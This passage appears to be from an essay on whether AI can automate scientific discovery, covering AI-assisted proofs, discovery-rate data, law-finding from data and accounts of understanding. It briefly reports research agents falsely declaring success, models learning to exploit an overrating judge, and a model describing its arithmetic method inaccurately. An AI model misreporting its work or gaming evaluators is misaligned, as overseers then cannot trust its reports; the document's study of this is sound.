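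Alpöge did much more than ask for a proof. Mathematicians already knew how to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One of those proofs relies on functions with repeated zeros, and nobody had found a substitute for them that worked with whole numbers. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in number theory. This led them to a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves as a counterpart to a repeated zero, and Claude suggested how long the chain had to be. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it outside Alpöge's expertise.

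The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had to use their own judgement to confirm that this formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

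Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a network. It runs in linear time, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier method without random choices was already extremely close to linear. The extra factor in its running time grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. Nobody could have found this improvement by timing programs, as AlphaEvolve might, because it only shows up in a proof. Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified the proof themselves and then simplified it.

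According to a Quanta report that Torres summarises, OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, most of which took a single prompt. Aaronson (2026) counts 372 in his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

Another October result concerns multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to the power ω, and ω is 3 for the method taught in school. Mathematicians had lowered ω to 2.371339 by 2024. Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI lowered ω to 2.25 and proved in November that no method can do better.

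### The claim that AI only recombines

In June 2026, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues wrote in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that AI systems used in isolation interpolate but do not extrapolate. They expected AI to excel at exploring the "adjacent possible", the extensions and combinations already implicit in what people know, while human scientists would create new spaces of possibilities.

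This became hard to defend for mathematics within months. Nobody had proved that ω was above 2, and Aaronson had not expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code (a way of representing data with built-in redundancy), and that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI.

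Some of the other proofs rely on familiar material. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and both proofs end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". But human mathematicians also build new proofs out of old techniques. If recombining old techniques can settle the Riemann hypothesis, we learn little about a method's limits by calling it recombination.

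Jimenez and colleagues claim that people decide which questions matter, and this still holds because people posed all of these famous problems. Whether the systems understand what they prove is a separate question.

### Whether discoveries are speeding up

A few famous results do not show that discovery as a whole is faster, so in the note METR published in August 2026, Cunningham and Rush collected public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for a change of pace around January 2026 and found the clearest change in security. The table shows reports of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in the first six to eight months of 2026.

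| Software | Yearly rate in 2026 as a multiple of 2025 | Share of 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | about 11 | 46% |
| cURL | about 8 | 42% |
| Firefox | about 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | about 2.5 | 1.3% |

Many of the new discoveries are minor. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws whose discovery was credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. That gap may narrow, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after someone reports it.

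Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but the number of papers doesn't measure their value. AI had also helped to solve three problems from well-known lists.

They found no clear acceleration in any of seven records for algorithms. For example, the chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and nobody had set a new record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since October 2023. This counts against the view that AI needs only a quick way to check its answers, because a program's speed is about as easy to check as anything in science.

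Cunningham and Rush suggest several explanations. People may have spent far more on finding security flaws. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of access to one of its models for finding and fixing them. AI companies may also be keeping better algorithms secret. Or AI may be worse at this kind of problem.

A fourth explanation is that a large improvement to one component can improve the whole system only slightly. AlphaEvolve made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini model 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Amdahl's formula implies that the operation originally took only about 5% of that time.

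Some of these findings were soon out of date. In August, Cunningham and Rush counted one solved problem among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and a person had solved it. In September, an OpenAI model solved a second by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Cunningham and Rush also found that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010. In October it fell by about 0.12, or 50 times as much. A record that moves in rare jumps can look flat until just before a jump, so the August data were weak evidence against an acceleration. But a lower ω may do little for AI research, because earlier record matrix multiplication algorithms have been faster only for matrices far larger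 than anyone uses.

All of these records come from fields that track results numerically. As Cunningham and Rush point out, peers usually judge the work of physicists, chemists and biologists qualitatively, and no single number captures it. So we can't tell from these records whether AI is speeding up those sciences.

### Whole research projects

AI research partly fits this method, since an agent can check whether a program runs but not whether a paper is worth writing. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes six agents, each responsible for a stage of research, that attempted four machine learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiment. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author.

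Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failures. The agents fell back on defaults from their training data, drifted away from the plan when it became hard to carry out, and lost track of earlier work during long tasks. They declared success despite obvious failures. They knew too little about the field and designed experiments with poor scientific taste. Newer models lose track less easily, and METR's time horizons reflect some of that progress. Poor taste and false declarations of success are harder to fix, because that requires a judge that can recognise a good experiment.

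Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had reported a similar success in 2025. It submitted three papers by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Like the paper at Agents4Science, this shows that AI can sometimes meet the standard of a workshop or an experimental conference, but not that it can do so regularly. Reviewers also judge a finished paper without knowing whether the project was the best use of the researchers' time.

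### The case for transfer

One reason to expect transfer is that the models behind these results are general-purpose. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and also writes most of Anthropic's code. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Yudkowsky considers this proof stronger evidence than earlier results because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, whereas the earlier problems might just have happened to suit AI. He says that a week before the proof, forecasters still did not expect one until 2035.

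His claim covers only what we can test, so defenders of premise 4 need a way to test more. One option is a learned judge, a model that scores work roughly as an expert would. Jimenez and colleagues describe teams in which one agent proposes a model of a phenomenon, another looks for inconsistencies, a third tests the model's predictions against data, and a fourth coordinates the others. Such a team could reject many bad ideas before a person or a laboratory spent time on them.

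An AI can also test ideas in simulation. With an accurate computer model of a galaxy or a molecule, it can try an idea in seconds instead of waiting for an observation. Jimenez and colleagues expect AI to speed up cosmology, climate science and particle physics in this way. Several of them helped build Denario, a team of agents, and asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity physically sensible. Denario found them on its own, though this problem is closer to mathematics than to experiment.

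Experiments can also test proposed answers. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) points out that nature may be hard to understand but, unlike an opponent in business or war, does not try to deceive the scientist. He argues that machines can already do each component of science, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. If he is right, every science has a verifier, but in some sciences it is slow, noisy and expensive.

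### The case against transfer

A search that relies on a learned judge tends to select candidates that the judge overrates. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) reports that AI evaluators often gave research outputs higher scores than human evaluators did. A judge that overrates every candidate equally can still rank them correctly, but errors that differ between candidates can change the ranking. If these errors vary as much as the candidates' true quality, and both follow a bell curve, half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over the average will be error. Considering more candidates raises the winner's score, but half of its lead is still error. Training a model against such a judge can be worse, because the model may learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

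Exact measurements can fail in a similar way. Cunningham and Rush mention a claimed record of 1.828 seconds in a public contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The organisers have not acknowledged the record, and there are doubts about whether the entry followed the purpose of the contest or only the letter of its rules. The timer was accurate, but it did not measure everything the organisers cared about.

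Simulations contain only the physics their programmers put in, so they can show what a theory implies but not that the theory is wrong. They are most reliable where scientists already understand the basic laws, which excludes many of the most important questions in biology and medicine.

Research taste may be the hardest ability to train. A program can be tested in seconds, and a model can learn from millions of test results. It may take ten years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and we rarely find out what would have happened if the scientist had chosen differently. Past papers and citations provide some data, but they mostly record what people published and what became popular. Jimenez and colleagues warn that AI judges may reward proposals for resembling earlier work. King, who is optimistic about AI scientists, writes that people are still better at identifying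 questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". He also says that researchers have not yet worked out how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

Defenders can reply that taste is easier to learn in AI research than elsewhere, since many experiments take days instead of years. A system with good taste in AI research could build a successor that learns from far fewer examples and might need only a modest amount of data from biology. Chalmers similarly argued that the self-improving system need not be a good scientist itself. This reply makes premise 4 more plausible, but it depends on AI being able to learn from scarce and noisy feedback, which the successes in mathematics did not require.

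The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, which found that models' time horizons were growing fast but that the models failed to design useful evaluations. We would expect this if skill at checkable tasks carried over only weakly to tasks that need judgement, though even then models could catch up on those tasks later.

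## Getting predictions and formulas from data

Premise 5 is that science requires only processing data and generating hypotheses, or that any gap between doing these things and understanding will close. Programs have been turning data into formulas since the 1970s. How much of science these programs cover depends on what people had to do before the programs could start.

### From planetary distances to Kepler's law

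Ordinary regression starts with an equation of a chosen form, such as a straight line, and finds the numbers that best fit the data. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. Pat Langley and others in Herbert Simon's research group developed one of the first programs to do this, BACON. If two quantities rose together, BACON divided one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. It repeated this with the new quantities until it found one that stayed constant.

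Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P). The table gives D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years. D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these to get D³/P², which is almost the same for every planet.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
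|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) reported that a later version of BACON also found Ohm's law, Coulomb's law of electric force, the ideal gas law and Galileo's laws for pendulums and constant acceleration.

The search for Kepler's law took three steps because people had already picked distance and period out of everything one could record about a planet, asked whether the two were related, and supplied clean data. Astronomers had to calculate the planets' distances from the Sun using angles measured on a moving Earth, and to do that they had to assume that the planets go round the Sun. A Dutch critique, *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, objects that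 BACON's data and methods differed from those of the laws' discoverers.

People can also find Kepler's law when given the right two columns of numbers. In an experiment described in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planetary data without knowing what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using search methods similar to BACON's. So finding the formula was probably not the hardest part of Kepler's work.

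Someone also has to decide how close to constant D³/P² has to be. Mercury's value is 0.998 only because of rounding, and it comes within a few millionths of 1 with the more precise figures in Wolfram's *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (2019). But part of the difference between Jupiter's 1.001 and 1 is real. In Newton's theory, D³/P² is proportional to the combined mass of the Sun and the planet, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. With a tolerance loose enough to find Kepler's law in this table, nobody would notice that the law is only approximate.

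Later programs could search for much more complicated formulas. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, recovered equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a set of textbooks. It used clues such as the units of the variables and symmetries in the data to break a hard problem into easier ones. But like BACON, it started from a table of variables that people had chosen.

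### Language models that look for laws

The Feynman equations became a standard test. *InsightSR* (2026), a system that uses a language model to guide the search, recovers 95% of them exactly. With slight noise in the data, it still predicts 79% of them to within 10%. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that these equations were probably in the language models' training data, so the models may be recalling them.

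LLM-SRBench is a benchmark designed to make remembering known equations less useful. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), 128 of its 239 problems combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones, and the rest rewrite known equations in unfamiliar forms. On the rewritten equations, InsightSR makes predictions within 10% in 80% of cases, up from 50% for the previous best system. Recovering the formula itself is harder. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* found that several methods recovered the correct form in fewer than 10% of cases, even when any values of the constants were accepted. The two results come from different systems and are not directly comparable, but a formula can evidently predict well without being the right one.

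Huang, Liu and colleagues found the same with real scientific data in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026). They asked 14 models to find formulas for 118 problems from published research in six disciplines. The formulas from the best model, GPT-6, fitted new data about as well as the best published ones. The researchers also checked whether each formula respected the known scientific constraints of its problem. When two models' formulas differed in fit, the better-fitting one also respected the constraints better only 54% of the time (counting ties as half), which is barely better than chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

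In a second test, Huang and colleagues added new terms to each published formula and hid the result inside a simulator. For example, they added a term for how an earthquake's energy fades with distance. The models chose inputs, observed the outputs and tried to work out the law. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of problems and the much older GPT-4o-mini in none. Memory helped the models recover only the published part of the law. They recovered that part 92% of the time on average when every model could recite the published formula and 61% when none could, but they recovered the complete law in only 12% to 13% of cases either way. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 39% of problems based on formulas that no model could recite, so its success was not mainly due to recall.

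*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) took away more of the help that BACON had. Its benchmark has 80 simulated systems, such as a tank containing two populations of microbes. An agent is told what it can measure and control, but has to discover whether there are hidden quantities and how everything interacts. It runs experiments within a limited budget and proposes models, and a program fits the constants. The final model is then tested in conditions the agent never saw, such as longer runs and unfamiliar interventions.

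GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Ji and colleagues also tried older methods, including symbolic regression, on the 64 systems without randomness. Together these methods solved 14, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved 39. So the best agents can now do some of the work that BACON's programmers had to do themselves.

When agents failed, they usually had enough data but had not thought of the right structure for the model. Ji and colleagues fitted the true model, with its constants left unknown, to the experiments from each of the 490 failed attempts, and it passed in 55% of cases. Revealing every hidden quantity did not help much. Four agents retried 18 of the systems this way and succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, compared with eight before.

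The agents also relied too much on how well a formula fit the data they had. In the microbe tank, the model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its first proposal and reduced the error by 76% on the data it had. But the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126, because the revised version let one population grow without limit once it passed a certain size. The agent's experiments had never brought the population to that size at the lowest feeding rate.

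These results support premise 5 in part. The large gap between the best models and the rest suggests that models get better at finding structure as they improve. However, Ji and colleagues guaranteed that the agents could express every correct answer in the modelling language they received, and that they could collect enough evidence to find it within their budget. Scientists studying nature have neither guarantee, and they sometimes have to invent the concepts a theory needs.

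### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky has suggested that a much better reasoner would need very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. If he is right, a superintelligence could do much of physics without waiting for experiments.

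titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another. But if a webcam films two falling apples, both accelerate downwards at the same rate and neither visibly moves towards the other. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, accelerate towards each other at about 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times lower because of an arithmetic slip.) In ten seconds, each would move by about the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder.

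To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that something out of view is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. It could more easily suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built general relativity on the fact that an accelerating spaceship and the surface of a planet look the same from inside a small room. His theory is therefore consistent with the video, but the video gives no reason to prefer it.

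We can also work out how much information three frames contain. Suppose the apple is 200 pixels from the top of the image in the first frame, 216 in the second and 243 in the third. It moves 16 pixels and then 27, so its acceleration is 11 pixels per frame squared. Without the number of centimetres per pixel and the time between frames, the AI cannot convert this to metres per second squared. It also cannot check that the acceleration is constant, because that would take a fourth frame.

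If each position is accurate to within half a pixel, the acceleration could be wrong by as much as 2 pixels per frame squared, or 18%. Near the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections to Newton's theory are about 7 parts in 10 billion, the size of GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The measurement would have to be hundreds of millions of times more precise to detect a difference that small. It is too imprecise even to detect Newton's inverse-square law, since gravity strengthens by only about 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall.

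Evidence that distinguishes the two theories came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Astronomers needed telescopes and long records to measure the extra rotation, and a solar eclipse to measure the bending of starlight.

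On a weaker reading, Yudkowsky meant only that the AI would come up with the equations. An AI that had explored enough mathematics might well do so, but it wouldn't need the webcam. As titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations. But an AI can only use a theory to achieve something if it has some reason to believe the theory.

### Whether simplicity can choose between theories

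The apple is an extreme case of underdetermination, where several theories fit the same data equally well. Better data often helps, as it did with Mercury's orbit. But Ji and colleagues found the same problem in models that had passed demanding tests. Of 230 successful models, 224 contained different terms from the true model, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. Some of these may be the same law in another form, but others misdescribe how the system works. For example, GPT-6 Astra's successful model of the microbe tank had the wrong population using up each resource.

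*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) warns that in physics, too, a model can pass every available test of fit and still have the wrong mechanism.

The usual reply is that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Ray Solomonoff made this idea exact by treating each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the data. Before any data is observed, each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. His method then discards every program whose output does not match the observed data.

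On this view, an ideal reasoner needs little evidence. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim guess that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits) of code. Each useful bit of evidence halves the weight of the remaining programs, so a few thousand useful bits might be enough to identify the right laws, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

But most of those bits are not useful. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on reveals hardly more than a toy camera would. The program also has to output the image's pixels, so it must describe everything that links the laws to the picture, including the camera, the light, the apple and the planet. That description is far longer than the laws. The reasoner favours the shortest program overall, so it may prefer cruder physics that is easier to connect to the image. For three frames,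 "a red patch speeds up by 11 pixels per frame" is much shorter than a program that simulates the Earth and everything on it.

Defenders reply that the link might take up only a few megabytes, so a long enough video of a varied scene could still suffice. That may be true, but defenders who argue this give up the claim about the third frame. Also, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because none can determine what every possible program will output. A real AI would have to take shortcuts, and nobody knows how much more data these would require.

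Simplicity also depends on what one already knows. Newton's law of gravity takes fewer symbols to write down than Einstein's equations, unless one has already adopted the mathematics of curved space. Defenders note that Einstein was confident of his theory before the eclipse measurements confirmed it. But he was trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, which rested on decades of experiments with electricity, magnetism and light, and an AI that has seen only an apple would not have the results of those experiments.

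The link between law and data can also be wrong when the law is right. In 2011, the OPERA experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recount that faulty equipment had affected the timing, so the error was in the description of the apparatus and not in relativity. titotal illustrated the webcam argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were generated by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

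### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton later explained their orbits by a force that also acts on objects on Earth. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had the same basic design as a language model, but predicted the next position instead of the next word. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

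They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If the model had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and did not include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

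The model may have failed because the task did not require it to represent forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a model can continue an ellipse without representing gravity. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own path, so the model could not infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula was still wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

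Something similar happened with the board game Othello. Models trained to predict legal moves learned little more than that task required. They often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal next moves were the same as on the real board.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the orbits of planets in five solar systems. For each system, they supplied ten values of a quantity without saying that it was the force, and asked the models to predict the rest. The predictions were mostly poor, although the models' training data certainly covered Newton's law. This was a small test of models from 2025, and the results of Ji and colleagues suggest that current agents would do better, at least if they could fit formulas to the data.

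In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a similar model to learn gravity by building in three assumptions. Vafa and colleagues' model had divided space into 7,000 strips in each direction and started out treating neighbouring strips as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, so that nearby points started out close together. They also added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the model could use.

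The last change determined what the model learned. The researchers looked for physical quantities in its internal activity and measured how well they could recover them, with a score of 1 being perfect.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the model was given 100 positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and extended the curve, as Kepler might have done. Two positions were too few to fit an ellipse, so the version given only two computed the force instead. The version that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept it and discarded the one that had found Newton's force.

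People also contributed a lot to this success. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its last two. They also gave every star the same mass. If the masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough to calculate the force. They found the force inside the model because they knew to look for it. They acknowledge that a fully automatic physicist would also need a way to extract a law that nobody has thought of.

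### Forecasting the weather without a stated law

A prediction can be useful even if nobody can extract a law from it. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI in physics has roughly reversed the human order of discovery. People went from predicting patterns to finding formulas such as Kepler's, and then to general principles. The best-known AI systems began with formulas, as BACON did, and have moved towards pure prediction. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learns from past weather instead of solving the equations for the motion of air. Shalyt and colleagues report that systems like this are often more accurate than conventional methods. They attribute the shift to what developers have chosen to optimise, so the shift does not show that AI cannot find laws.

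A more accurate forecast is useful even without an equation. If a town learns a day earlier that a hurricane is coming, people have an extra day to evacuate, whether or not the forecasting model contains any law of physics.

But meteorologists already knew the laws that govern the atmosphere. Their difficulty was the enormous amount of computing needed to solve the equations, which a learned model reduces. They also decided what to measure and spent decades collecting the data. Even the historical record that GraphCast learned from depends partly on physics, because meteorologists use a conventional physics-based model to fill in the gaps between observations.

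The main risk for a predictor without a law is that conditions change. Of the older methods' models that failed on Ji and colleagues' benchmark, 96% failed the tests that went beyond the usual range of conditions. A learned weather model could have the same problem with hurricanes if the oceans become warmer than any in its records, and forecasters might not discover this until the model mispredicted a storm.

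## Whether formulas amount to scientific understanding

A formula can fit the data, and a forecast can be accurate, without anyone knowing why. Premise 5 assumes either that science needs only such results or that AI will close any gap between them and understanding. To judge this premise, we need to know what understanding is. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and each suggests a different test for a machine.

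### Three accounts of understanding

On the most familiar account, people understand a phenomenon when they grasp why it occurs. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't explain how wiring starts a fire. In Wei's analysis, everyday understanding requires a second explanation, of why the faulty wiring explains the fire. This might be that a damaged wire gets hot enough to set wood alight. Understanding also comes in degrees. "The Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit" may be good enough in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar.

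We could test a machine for understanding by asking it why something happens and then repeatedly asking why its answers are true. The questions would have to be about phenomena that nobody has explained in print, because a language model is trained on millions of human explanations and may be repeating them, as a child might.

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as an ability. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it in a given case, without an exact calculation. Someone who understands that a gas consists of moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. A machine would show this ability by using a theory in cases where it can't have memorised the answer. We might tell it that gravity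 weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and ask what would happen to a planet on a circular orbit. (The slightest disturbance would send it spiralling into the Sun or away from it.)

A third account equates understanding with compression, which means deriving many facts from few principles. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes this exact with a measure from information theory. Let L(D) be the number of bits it takes to list the data, L(H) the number it takes to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number still needed to recover the data from the hypothesis. The hypothesis compresses the data if

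L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Suppose astronomers list the distances and orbital periods of 1,000 asteroids, using 20 bits for each number. The list takes 40,000 bits. Kepler's third law lets them calculate each period from the distance, so they only need to store the distances (20,000 bits), the law (perhaps 100 bits) and small corrections (perhaps 3,000 bits), or 23,100 bits in all. A lookup table saves nothing, and it gets longer with every new asteroid.

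Freeborn uses the history of astronomy to show how compression can deepen. Tycho Brahe could predict a planet's position by interpolating between his observations. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of distance. Gauss then showed that the square could come from space having three dimensions, since an influence that spreads evenly in all directions through such a space weakens at that rate. In Freeborn's view, each understood the orbits better than the one before, and even Brahe understood them a little.

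A machine would give evidence of this kind of understanding if it used one compact mechanism for many tasks instead of memorised answers. The mechanism also has to correspond to something real. An image classifier can compress its training pictures by learning that cows stand on grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

People who can explain a method can usually apply it, which is why teachers ask students for explanations. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference is unreliable for language models, which run many partly independent mechanisms at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. But when Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which is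 a correct way to add but not what it had done. A language model's fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that it can apply what it explains, and we have to test each ability separately.

### The kind of discovery AI has not made

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into three rough kinds and look for human and AI examples of each.

| Kind of discovery | Human examples | AI examples |
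|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | transistors, antennas | predicting protein structures and the weather |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Lorentz force | a formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New principle or mathematical framework | calculus, field theory | none |

The boundaries are loose. General relativity, for example, is a new framework, and the description of a black hole is technically just one solution of its equations. But that solution changed how physicists saw the whole theory. Still, the authors found nothing to put in the last cell, and they don't expect the current trend to fill it. AI for physics has moved from formulas back to prediction alone, which takes it further from principles.

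They argue that the failures of a pure predictor cannot cause the kind of crisis that produces a new theory. Physicists can respond to a failed theory by asking which of its explicit assumptions is wrong, but the developers of a network that mispredicts have no assumption to question and can only train it again.

Shalyt and colleagues think AI's weakness is judgement, not originality. A computer can generate millions of new ideas, but someone has to judge which are worth years of work, such as the decade Einstein spent on relativity. The best physicists are good at this but rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would accept, whereas Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller went against prevailing expectations for years before they discovered a new class of superconductors.

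### The argument that language models lack abduction

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more specific diagnosis. He starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of inference into three kinds. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as when astronomers use Newton's law to calculate where a planet will be next year. Induction derives a rule from many cases, as BACON derived Kepler's law from a table. Abduction infers a new hypothesis that would explain an observation. Astronomers used abduction in the nineteenth century when they found that Mercury's orbit rotated slightly too fast and inferred that an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, was pulling on it. Their hypothesis was wrong, and the correct explanation was a new law of gravity.

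Zahavy accepts that AI is good at induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but he considers language models "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms. His case study is general relativity, which he argues Einstein cannot have found by fitting data, because Newton's theory already fit almost all of it. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and most astronomers attributed it to a supposed planet, Vulcan. An AI trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had very few to reduce.

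Einstein began instead with a thought experiment in 1907, when he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. In 1912 he saw that he needed the mathematics of curved space and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. By 1913 they had almost found the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915.

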